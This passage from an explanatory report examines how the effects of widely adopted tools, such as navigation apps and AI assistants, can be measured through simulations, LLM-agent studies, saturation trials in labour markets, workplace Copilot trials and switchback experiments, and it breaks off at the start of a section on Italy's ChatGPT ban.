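| 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 45 | −15 | −9,000 |

Each extra driver slows everyone else on the street by three seconds. Up to 150 drivers, a newcomer saves more time than the others together lose. Beyond that, the others lose more than the newcomer saves, but the newcomer still saves some time. Drivers therefore have reason to keep joining until there are 300 and the saving is gone. The street gets 600 drivers only if the app sends them all at once, before its travel times reflect the added traffic.

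To simulate this, a researcher could create 1,000 agents, 600 of them with the app. App users take whichever road was faster yesterday, and everyone else takes the main road. The agents interact only through the travel time on the side street. On the first morning, all 600 app users take the side street and spend 45 minutes there. They all avoid it the next morning and return the morning after. Their average trip takes 37.5 minutes, 7.5 minutes longer than before the app existed.

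The result depends heavily on what share of the app users on the slower road switch each day. If only a tenth do, the number on the side street climbs to about 300 within a week. It then stays between about 284 and 316, and both roads take about 30 minutes.

Real simulations usually include some randomness, for example in which drivers switch, so researchers run each setting many times and report the average and the spread. They repeat these runs with the adoption share set to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They also calibrate the model by adjusting numbers such as the 15 and the 20 in the formula until the simulated traffic matches counts from real roads.

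The example so far leaves out any effect on non-users. Suppose instead that the main road takes 20 + m/100 minutes with m drivers on it. It still takes 30 minutes when all 1,000 use it, but each driver who leaves shortens the trip for those who stay. If app users choose freely, they stop switching when 250 drivers are on the side street and both roads take 27.5 minutes. Every driver then saves 2.5 minutes, including those without the app.

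A per-user trial at that point would find no difference between users and non-users, even though the app saves 2,500 minutes every morning. With the original main road and 300 drivers on the side street, a trial would also find no difference, but in that case the app saves no time.

### Route apps in Los Angeles

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Alexandre Bayen, applied the same reasoning to real road maps. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) modelled the I-210 freeway in Pasadena and two local roads parallel to it. With no app users, most traffic stays on the freeway. As the share of app users rises, more drivers take the local roads, and travel times on all three roads become equal when about 17% of drivers use the app.

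*The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that Bayen supervised, reports a similar figure of 18% in an example with one highway and two side roads. In that example, 20,000 vehicles an hour try to use roads that can carry 10,000, so the figure is not an estimate for any real city. But the example shows that a minority of drivers can use up the whole advantage of a shortcut.

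These two studies calculate where traffic settles instead of simulating each car. Cabannes did the same for the whole Los Angeles area, with 96,077 origin-destination pairs, raising the share of app users one percentage point at a time. For one busy trip, from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users took the same shortcut until the share of app users reached 35%. By then, drivers on other trips had crowded the shortcut so much that it was no longer faster.

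Cabannes also used an agent-based simulation of the I-210, with more than 75,000 vehicles entering the network each hour. Simulated app users could change route every minute, while other drivers kept to a planned route. The simulation varied the share of app users from 10% to 90%, but only for one trip. Above about 30%, the app's advice got worse because it did not account for its own effect on traffic. Many drivers switched to the same road because it looked fast, and it was crowded when they arrived. This was a milder version of what happened with the 600 drivers on the side street.

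Whether apps save time overall depends on what other drivers already know. Cabannes shows this with the Braess network, a well-known puzzle. In it, 100 drivers can take either of two outer routes, each with a wide road that always takes 20 minutes and a narrow road that takes 10 minutes plus 6 seconds for every driver on it. (These figures treat the dissertation's unit of time as ten minutes.) A third route avoids the wide roads by connecting the two narrow ones with a 2.5-minute link. App users know all three routes.

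| Routes that non-users know | Trip with no app users | The first app user's trip | Trip when everyone has the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one through the link | 42.5 minutes | 40 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| Only the two outer ones | 35 minutes | 32.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

The first app user saves 2.5 minutes in both cases, so a small trial would give the same result in each. In the first case, the app spreads drivers out, which also helps non-users, and full adoption makes everyone's trip 5 minutes shorter. In the second, the app draws drivers onto the same narrow roads, and full adoption makes everyone's trip 2.5 minutes longer.

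### Costs to people on the side streets

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) found that wider app use in Los Angeles reduced average travel time and total distance driven, assuming that drivers without an app know little about small roads. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), wider use also sharply increased the share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads.

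Traffic data from near the I-210 support part of this account. On 10 March 2014, the freeway and the local routes beside it took about the same time between 4 and 5 p.m., as expected if drivers were switching to whichever was faster. Cabannes reports that evening rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway at one exit tripled between 2014 and 2017. The local routes became about 20% slower between 2014 and 2015, adding around five minutes to the trip. The data don't identify which cars were following an app, and some of the growth may have come from more people travelling.

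Travel time on the freeway itself stayed at about 15 minutes, so these data show no sign of the benefit to non-users that the simulations predict. Cabannes suggests that new drivers may have replaced those who left, or that too few left to make a difference. A simulation with a fixed number of trips rules out the first explanation by assumption.

These simulations usually don't include the people who live on the side streets as agents. In the two-road example, drivers gain nothing once 300 of them use the side street, but its residents now have 300 extra cars passing every morning. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology and identified both congestion and safety problems for residents. News articles show that such problems occur, but not how common they are.

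Some towns have responded by changing their roads. Fremont, California, added speed bumps and stop signs, and Leonia, New Jersey, restricted access for non-residents. A simulation with a fixed map leaves out such responses, so it may overstate how much traffic a residential street would eventually get.

### Emissions in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, ran agent-based simulations of the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used the GPS records of 2% to 5% of registered vehicles to estimate where people travel, and got routes from real services, including Google Maps, TomTom, Mapbox and Bing Maps. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran each step ten times with a different random selection of drivers following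 the service.

Drivers without a service tried to take the fastest route but misjudged it. To simulate their mistakes, the researchers multiplied the expected time on each stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing the route. Ranges of 1 to 3 and 1 to 7 gave consistent results.

When traffic was heavy, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use, and emissions followed a different pattern in each city.

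| City | Fall in road segments used at full adoption | CO₂ emissions as adoption rises |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | Google Maps and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption; Mapbox and Bing Maps: lowest at 60–70% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service; with four services, later rise above the level without a service, by up to 9.1% |

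TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed much the same pattern as the other services. A route that saves fuel for one driver may no longer save fuel when many drivers take it.

Apps moved traffic from freeways to small roads in the Los Angeles models, but towards main roads in the Italian simulation, where the main roads' share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%. The most likely explanation is that they make different assumptions about drivers without an app. The Los Angeles models keep these drivers on the big roads, so an app can only spread them out. The Italian simulation scatters them over many roads by giving them random errors, so an app brings them together. Real drivers probably include both kinds, and data on the routes people take without an app would show which assumption is closer to the truth in a given city.

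To find out why the benefits are lost, Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all the cars made the same trip, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the fall levelled off. Using fewer streets therefore stopped the improvement only when the streams also got in each other's way at junctions.

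The services' routes in this study reflected typical traffic, so the simulated apps could not respond to jams that their own advice created. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that adding this feedback would make traffic more concentrated. It could instead spread traffic out if apps sent later drivers around a jam.

### How a population could become locked into AI use

Simulations can also follow changes that take months or years. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, from November 2026, models people who do a task either with AI or with their own skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work done without AI is worth as much as the person's skill, while work done with AI is worth a fixed amount, b, for everyone. Skill grows towards 1 while people work without AI and shrinks towards 0 while they rely on it. From time to time, each person compares results with a randomly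 chosen peer and is more likely to copy the peer's way of working if the peer is doing better.

In the simplest version, a population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, meaning that work with AI is better than an expert's. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the population returns to unaided work only if b is below 0.32, with the model's default settings. If b is between 0.32 and 1, a population where everyone uses AI, or no one does, stays that way.

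Returning to unaided work is harder because someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, so few people copy them. They improve with practice, but they may go back to AI before they are good enough for many others to copy. Unaided work spreads only if each person who tries it wins over more than one AI user, on average, before going back. The paper proves that it spreads when these people's average skill before going back is higher than b.

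If people copied each other almost regardless of results, the threshold for returning would be

ρ / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider how they work. The default ρ of 0.4 gives 0.29, a little below the 0.32 that applies when people favour successful peers. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which skill erodes affects neither threshold. It matters in a mixed population, where faster erosion means that fewer AI users are enough to tip everyone into relying on AI.

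Suppose b is 0.6 and everyone has come to rely on AI. If researchers took it away from a few people for a short trial, those people would have no skill left, and the researchers would find that AI improves each person's work by 0.6. But if no one had ever adopted AI, everyone's work would be worth 1, so AI has made their work worse by 0.4. Most of this gap comes from users' own past use, which a short trial cannot undo.

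Because each person's skill depends on their own past, the adoption share and the average skill don't determine what happens next. For example, two populations with b at 0.6 can end up differently even if 70% of people in each use AI and 60% are fully skilled, while the rest have no skill. In the first, all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are skilled. This population goes back to working without AI, according to the boundary that the paper fits to its simulations. In the second, 30% of the non-users and 73% of the AI users are skilled, and everyone ends up relying on AI. The non-users' skill matters more because other people can see its results and copy them, while the AI users' skill is eroding.

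A temporary advantage can also lock a population into using AI. In one set of simulations, b rose from 0.6 to 1.2 temporarily, as it might when prices are low, and then fell back. People also occasionally chose a way of working at random. No population stayed with AI after the advantage lasted 15 time units, but all of them did after it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

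The paper does not calibrate the model to data, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model also assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's skill, which was apparently not true of the Kenyan entrepreneurs. If AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, as the diversity formula for stories suggests it might, returning to work without AI becomes easier. If the loss is large enough, some people keep working without AI and the population does not get locked in. The model's most useful result is probably that relearning and erosion have different effects. To find out whether people could stop relying on AI, researchers need to measure how quickly people regain a skill as well as how quickly they lose it.

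### Simulated people and real people

A simulation can match past data and still predict poorly. When Cabannes calibrated a simulation of traffic in Fremont, an early version accounted for 90% of the variation in the traffic counts used to tune it, but only 81% in counts set aside for testing, because the tuning had partly fit quirks of the first set. Testing on separate data can reveal this problem, but not whether people would still follow the simulation's rules when many more of them have the tool.

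Different rules can also produce the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, cite Thomas Schelling's segregation models from the early 1970s as an example. Those models suggest that neighbourhoods can become segregated merely because people dislike living near another group. They do not show that real cities became segregated this way, since housing discrimination can produce the same result. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but not that it is necessary.

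Many researchers now use language models instead of simple rules to decide what agents do. They give the model a description of a person and ask what that person would do. Larooij and Törnberg argue that this makes agents seem more realistic but may make simulations harder to check. It is nearly impossible to find out why a language model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models also tend to turn descriptions of social groups into stereotypes. They may also reproduce the effect under study because their training data described it.

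In an earlier version of the review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg examined how 35 such studies had tested their simulations. The largest group, 14 studies, mainly noted a general resemblance to a well-known social pattern. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or language models, often about whether the behaviour was believable. Comparisons with data from real people, which are better evidence, were also common. Very few studies checked whether their results held up when the settings changed.

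Such checks matter because trivial changes can have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Changing the agents' description from a paragraph to a bulleted list with the same meaning reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The format changed cooperation by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only the second model would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

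In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave people and AI agents the same traffic warning. In their game, players choose between two identical roads every round, and each road takes longer the more players use it. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each round, players could see a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. A second message added a warning that many others would see the tip and might crowd that road.

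Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes with the tip alone. With the warning added, about 96% of the agents chose the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. They avoided the emptier road because they expected others to crowd it. Any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

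When people saw the tip and the warning, they spread out over both roads, because some usually followed the tip and others usually went against it. Trips in six groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, the same as in six groups who saw only the previous day's travel times. Nearly all the agents went against the tip, so anyone using them to predict how drivers would react to the warning would have forecast a severe traffic jam that didn't happen. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a review in which most studies comparing language-model agents with people found that the agents vary less.

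The agents' behaviour also depended on the model. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4 mini set to reason before answering, average trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. Agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, so newer models do not necessarily behave more like people.

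Part of the gap between people and agents may come from differences in how they were tested. The two parts ran at different times, only the people could earn money, and the agents were instructed to consider how others might react.

If people start letting AI agents choose their routes, traffic will depend partly on how those agents behave. Ezaki and colleagues tested groups that mixed agents and people. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80 minutes. AI agents on the road may therefore benefit the people who don't use them rather than those who do.

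### Finding the assumptions that matter

Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on what researchers want to claim. To suggest only that something could happen, it may be enough to show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one model or one random run. To explain why it happens, researchers need to vary the main parts of the design. Advice on policy requires the most checking, because people may treat a simulated effect as a prediction.

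By this standard, the skill-erosion model and the simulated pricing algorithms discussed earlier are good enough for deciding what to measure, but not for setting policy.

Varying the assumptions also shows which facts are worth collecting. In the original two-road example, the saving disappears at 300 drivers because each driver adds 1/20 of a minute to the trip on the side street. If a town knows only that this figure is between 1/15 and 1/25, the threshold could be anywhere from 225 to 375 drivers. The town could narrow this range by measuring the delay more accurately, but not by surveying drivers about how much they like the app.

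The total saving begins to fall at half the threshold, which could be as few as 113 drivers. The town would therefore have reason to start counting cars on the side street when about 100 drivers use it, while each is still saving more than eight minutes.

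## Staged rollouts: a French trial that varied the share of people treated

Simulated drivers follow rules that a researcher wrote. To learn how real people respond when a tool spreads, researchers have to let it spread and measure what happens. Companies already come close to this with staged rollouts, in which they give a new tool to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then all of them. But a rollout within one market can't separate the effect of wider use from everything else that changes in the meantime. To do that, researchers need to randomly assign different adoption shares to several markets, as in a trial of job counselling in France.

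### What a percentage rollout can hide

In the earlier interview contest, 100 applicants compete and a tool doubles the weight of anyone who uses it. Suppose a job site releases the tool in four monthly stages while a recovering economy raises the number of interviews from 20 to 30.

| Month | Applicants with the tool | Interviews | A user's chance | A non-user's chance | Everyone's chance if the tool did not exist |
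|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 39.6% | 19.8% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 30% |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | – | 30% |

For three months, users do about 20 percentage points better than non-users, whose chances hardly change. The company would reasonably conclude that the tool harms nobody and that a full launch will give everyone a 40% chance. In month 4, everyone has a 30% chance, the same as without the tool.

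Comparing users with non-users in the same month removes the recovery, but also the harm that both groups suffer from other people's use. Comparing non-users in month 3 with non-users in month 1 keeps that harm but adds the recovery, and here the two almost cancel out. Knowing the total number of interviews would not solve the problem, since the tool itself might have led employers to interview more people. The company would need a similar market without the tool to get the figures in the last column.

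A larger sample from the same marketplace does not help either, because it still covers only one market. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* reports experiments with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects each, but still notes that extra demand from customers with AI could change the search results that other customers see.

Rollouts often end before anyone can study wide use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week randomised test of an AI assistant for customer service at Alibaba. The 5,940 agents in the test made up 15.6% of the official agents on Alibaba's shopping site, Taobao. The test ended on 19 February 2024, and Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the next day, which left no comparison group.

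If people can choose when to start, non-users also differ from users. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of tools that write code from typed instructions. Engineers were more likely to try one of them, Copilot CLI, if their coworkers already used it. Their odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager used it as when none did. Colleagues may have persuaded each other, or the manager may have encouraged everyone. Either way, the remaining non-users would be concentrated in particular parts of the company.

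*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set out to double its programmers' output. Ten months after the company announced the target, the number of code changes per developer had nearly doubled. As AI-written changes multiplied, colleagues didn't have enough time to review them all. A small early trial could have missed this problem, because a handful of developers with the tool would hardly have added to the reviewers' work. The study can't establish the exact size of the tool's effect, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it.

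### Two rounds of random assignment in France

In 2007, the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates find work. A counsellor was supposed to meet each job seeker at least once a week. The agency earned up to €2,100 per person, with 25% paid when the person enrolled, 40% if they found a job with a contract of at least six months, and 35% if they were still employed six months after that.

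Earlier studies had mostly found that such counselling helped the people who received it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, tested whether those people were taking jobs from others. The paper became a 2013 journal article and is a standard example of a saturation design, in which researchers randomly assign each market a share of people to treat, then assign people within that market to treatment.

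The researchers treated the areas served by 235 public employment offices as separate labour markets and sorted them into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their eligible job seekers offered counselling, with one area at each level. Every month, they randomly selected the required share of newly eligible people in each area. The counselling agencies could not approach anyone else. Eligible people were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months, or for 12 of the previous 18.

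This gave the researchers two kinds of untreated job seeker. Some lived alongside people who had been offered counselling, and others, whom an ordinary trial doesn't include, lived in areas where nobody had.

### Direct effect, spillover and total effect

The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job when the trial began. About 43% of those offered counselling enrolled. Eight months later, the researchers asked who had a long-term job, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term one of at least six months. In areas without the programme, 37.6% had such a job.

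| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in long-term employment |
|---|---|---|
| People offered counselling and others in the same areas | Direct effect | +2.5 points |
| People not offered it in areas with the programme and people in areas without it | Spillover | −2.1 points |
| People offered it and people in areas without it | Direct effect plus spillover | +0.3 points |

(The last figure differs slightly from the sum of the others because of rounding.) A trial that randomised individuals within each area would have shown the gain of 2.5 points. Most of that gap arose because people not offered counselling did worse than they would have without the programme. Those offered it were hardly more likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme.

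These figures pool all the areas with the programme, whatever share of people it covered. The total effect, as defined in the Y(z, p) notation, compares everyone eligible in an area with the programme, whether or not they were offered it, with everyone eligible in an area without it. The next table shows the total effect for each share, calculated from the trial's separate estimates. All the figures are percentage-point differences from areas without the programme.

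| Share offered counselling | People not offered it | People offered it | All eligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 50% | −2.6 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| 75% | −3.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 100% | – | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The loss to people not offered counselling grows with the share of people offered it, as expected if the two groups were competing for the same jobs. But the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this pattern. The total effect of offering counselling to everyone eligible is +2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to +4.7, which includes both a small loss and a substantial gain.

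The evidence that some gains came at other people's expense is stronger than the evidence on how much. The pooled spillover of −2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. The spillover was much larger where jobs were scarce. Among people in high-unemployment areas who entered the trial as the 2008 recession began, those not offered counselling were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas without the programme. Elsewhere, the difference was only 0.9 points. This fits the researchers' theory that when employers have few vacancies, searching harder mainly changes who gets them.

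The spillover also appeared mainly among men, for whom it was −4.3 points. Crépon and colleagues had not expected this and have no firm explanation, so it may be partly chance.

Twelve months after the offer, people offered counselling were no longer significantly more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same areas. The programme seems mostly to have helped them find work a little sooner, while others found it a little later.

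### How the spillover changed the value of the programme

More than half of those offered counselling did not take it up, so the people who enrolled gained more than the averages above suggest. Crépon and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument for enrolment. They estimated that enrolling made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than untreated people in the same areas, and 3.6 points more likely than people in areas without the programme. This calculation assumes that competition would have harmed enrolled and unenrolled people equally.

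In an ordinary trial, the programme would have appeared to add 57 long-term jobs for every 1,000 people who enrolled. The more accurate comparison gives 36. But for every 1,000 people enrolled, the same areas had about 2,300 eligible people who had not enrolled, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them comes to 48 jobs. On these estimates, more people lost jobs than gained them, although the researchers warn against relying on the negative total because its margin of error includes zero.

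Counselling cost €585 more per person than the standard service. Without the spillover, €100,000 would have helped nearly ten people find long-term jobs about four months sooner, but the spillover cancelled this gain. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, attributes part of this result to low take-up. People who declined the offer got no help but still faced stronger competition from those who accepted.

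Even this trial did not measure the full spillover. On average, only 19% of young job seekers were eligible, which left many of their competitors outside the study. If about 35% of those offered counselling enrolled, as in the full sample, only about 7% of young job seekers received it even in the "100%" areas. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if nearly every job seeker had a counsellor, or an AI tool that did a similar job.

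### Danish job advice that lost its value as it spread

A Danish trial came closer to that situation. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits, all of whom had to log in to an official website every week. The site showed some of them the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations. It showed others alternative occupations, based on moves similar workers had made. A third group saw both.

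The researchers gave advice to a larger share of people in some regions than in others. Where the share was below 50%, the vacancy figures and the suggested occupations each raised people's working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where it was above 75%, people who got advice did about as well as people who didn't.

Unlike in France, the harm fell on other users of the advice. Job seekers with similar profiles received similar suggestions, so they applied for the same kinds of jobs and competed with each other. People without the advice lost nothing, and if anything did slightly better as it spread, so a study that looked for harm only among non-users would have found none.

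An ordinary trial of this advice would have found a large benefit early on and almost none once most people had the advice. Both results would have been correct for the share of people who had it at the time. When Altmann and colleagues ignored the differences between regions, the effects looked small.

### Microsoft Copilot in 66 firms

Most workplace trials of generative AI assign the tool to individual workers. The largest across different industries is probably the one reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, and the firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months.

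Workers with access spent 1.3 hours less on email each week. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%, for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They replied to about the same number of conversations as before. Time spent in meetings did not change significantly, even though people used Copilot more often in Teams than in any other application. Workers also did not become the main author of more documents.

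Dillon and colleagues think the difference comes from how much coordination each change requires. Anyone can change how they handle email without asking permission, but shortening a weekly meeting, or replacing it with an AI summary, requires everyone who attends to agree. At the time, Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, and the median worker had only one close coworker with access, or 11.9% of the team.

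To check whether a few more users would make a difference, the researchers compared workers whose share of coworkers with Copilot was above average to those whose share was below average, and found no significant differences. But even in the teams with more users, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, and the researchers had not assigned those shares at random. The trial therefore doesn't show whether meetings would get shorter if the whole team had Copilot.

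It also can't show whether the time saved on email would last. If everyone can write messages more quickly, people may send more of them, and each worker will have more to read. That effect would be hard to detect when only one colleague in eight has the tool. Widespread use could also reduce email, if whole teams drop email chains that no individual could drop alone.

### Trials that assign teams or schools

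Some newer trials study people who work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. This is useful evidence for a manager deciding how to staff a project, but it doesn't show what happens when competing companies all use AI to develop similar products.

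In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 150 teams of three students to five conditions, including one with no AI and one where teams could use it throughout a creative task. Because all three members of a team had the same access, the results include any effect teammates had on each other.

Assigning teams makes it harder to detect small effects. The trial had 450 participants, but only 30 teams per condition. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions. If team scores typically varied by 10 points, the trial could easily miss a real improvement of 4 points.

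Random assignment doesn't keep two groups separate when the outcome is a relationship between people. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, researchers randomly gave some of 316 employees from 42 teams an AI assistant with company-specific knowledge. After three months, those with the assistant had become more central in the company's collaboration networks. But if a user starts working with a non-user, the new link counts for both of them, so comparing the two groups could understate how much the network grew. If the user replaces one colleague with another, the replaced colleague loses a link.

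Education trials use both approaches. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) assigned individual pupils in English secondary schools to use an AI tutor or not while they revised science topics for four weeks. This design is sensible for finding out whether a pupil remembers more about photosynthesis, but it would be less suitable for finding out whether teachers change their lessons once the whole class has an AI tutor.

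*AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a study plan, proposes assigning whole classes or schools, partly because pupils might share the AI's help with classmates who lack it. If that is impractical, it proposes a stepped-wedge rollout, in which every school eventually gets the tool, but in several waves. If the order is random, the schools still waiting show what would have happened over the same months without the tool. The comparison ends when the last school joins, so the method suits effects that appear within a term or two better than ones that take years.

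Unlike the French and Danish trials, none of these AI trials varied the adoption share across competing markets. They can measure AI's effects within a team or school, but they leave out the people and firms that AI users compete with.

### Why a staged model release is a different exercise

AI developers also release models in stages, mainly to catch misuse and malfunctions before they affect too many people. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, over about nine months while it looked for signs of abuse. Developers now often release models first to selected testers or paying customers.

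This works for problems that a single user can reveal, such as a model that will explain how to make a weapon. Unusual failures are also more likely to turn up as more people try the model.

But a developer can learn little about the effects of adoption from such a release, even by recording everything users do. The first users are usually more eager or richer than later ones. Each stage tends to cover many countries at once, which leaves no market without the model. Freelancer.com's Bid Writer had the same limitation on a smaller scale, because only paying members could use it and they competed in the same market as everyone else. A new model may also barely change how many people use AI if competitors already offer similar ones.

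A company could learn much more by changing who gets access at each stage. Suppose a job site in 100 cities offered a cover-letter tool to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of applicants for a year, with 20 cities at each share. Comparing applicants without the tool in the 0% and 75% cities would show whether an unassisted letter loses value as the tool spreads. Comparing all applicants in the 0% and 100% cities would show whether a full launch helps them on average. The site would offer the tool to as many people, on average, as if it had offered it to half the applicants in every city.

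### What limits trials across markets

The biggest difficulty is finding enough markets. In the job-site example, suppose callback rates differ between cities by about 1 percentage point (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the tool. With 20 cities at each share, a comparison between two shares would have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of 0.9 points. With five cities at each share, the spillover would have to be at least 1.8 points for the same chance of detection. More applicants per city would not reduce these figures, because the uncertainty comes from differences between cities. Grouping similar cities before assigning shares, as the French researchers did with their areas, would help.

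With very few markets, even a perfect pattern may be weak evidence. Suppose a researcher randomly picks three of six towns for wide use of a tool, and non-users then do worst in exactly those three. There are 20 ways to pick the three towns, so this would happen one time in 20 even if the tool had no effect. With two towns out of four, it would happen one time in six.

New statistical methods can get more out of such trials, though they can't make up for having too few markets. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, developed tests that compare the outcomes of untreated people in markets where different shares were treated. One tests whether the spillover is zero for every person. Another tests whether any person's spillover exceeds a limit chosen in advance, which could be more useful to a regulator willing to accept small losses but not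 large ones.

Effects can also spread between local job markets. The French researchers considered their areas fairly separate because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. They got similar results when they left out the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme lay side by side. Any spread between areas would have harmed people in the comparison areas too, making the spillover look smaller than it was. In Denmark, according to slides by Altmann (2023), the researchers assigned municipalities control groups of 100%, 40% or 10%, then adjusted the shares to account for commuting between municipalities.

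Distance does little to separate markets for online work, because a programmer in India and another in Poland may apply for the same job on the same day. A freelancing site could divide its market by type of work instead, since web designers rarely compete with translators, but it would then have fewer markets and they would be less alike. It is also hard to find a market where nobody uses general-purpose AI. People in the Copilot trial's control group could still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever tools people already used.

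A short trial can miss later effects. If the French researchers had stopped after eight months, they would not have known that the gains would disappear. A trial of petrol pricing software that stopped after eight months would have missed much of the rise in German margins. But long trials are more exposed to outside events. In July 2008, the French ministry launched another, more profitable counselling scheme, and the private agencies largely stopped working on the experiment. The researchers had to leave out everyone who entered after that.

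Some rollouts can't be reversed if the results are bad. Users may have lost the skills they need to work without the tool, as in the simulation of lock-in, or employers may have stopped asking for cover letters. Keeping some markets at 0% until the results are known would limit the damage, but people there would have to wait for a tool that might help them. A company may find the wait hard to justify to customers, especially when a competitor offers something similar.

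### Switching a whole market on and off

When a tool's effects fade quickly, researchers can test it in a single market with a switchback experiment. They turn the tool on and off for everyone at randomly chosen times, then compare the periods with and without it. Because the order is random, a gradual change in the economy or the weather should affect both kinds of period about equally.

This would suit some effects of route apps. In the version of the two-road example where 250 app users take the side street, a per-user trial finds no benefit because everyone saves the same 2.5 minutes. If the app offered the side street on 20 randomly chosen weekdays and hid it on 20 others, the average trip would take 27.5 minutes on days when the app offered it and 30 minutes on days when it didn't. The city could also count cars on the side street on both kinds of days to measure how much traffic the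 app adds for residents.

The method fails if people remember what they learned while the tool was on. If all 250 drivers keep using the side street on the days when the app hides it, trips will take 27.5 minutes every day and the experiment will find no benefit. Researchers can leave longer gaps between periods and ignore the first few days after each switch, but drivers may not forget a shortcut for years. Similarly, an employer who has stopped trusting cover letters is unlikely to start again in a week when the tool is off. To measure lasting effects like these, researchers need separate markets that stay at their assigned shares for months or years.

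## Natural experiments: Italy's ChatGPT ban and the spread of a car-theft device

In spring 2023, a regulator's order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. This was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes access to a tool for some people or places and not for others. Companies rarely withdraw a popular tool from a whole market to study the effects, and natural experiments can affect far more people than a trial could. But they reveal the effects of adoption only if use changes across whole markets and researchers measure what happens to non-users for long enough. The spread of a car-tracking device through US cities met these conditions much better than the Italian ban did.

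### Four weeks without ChatGPT

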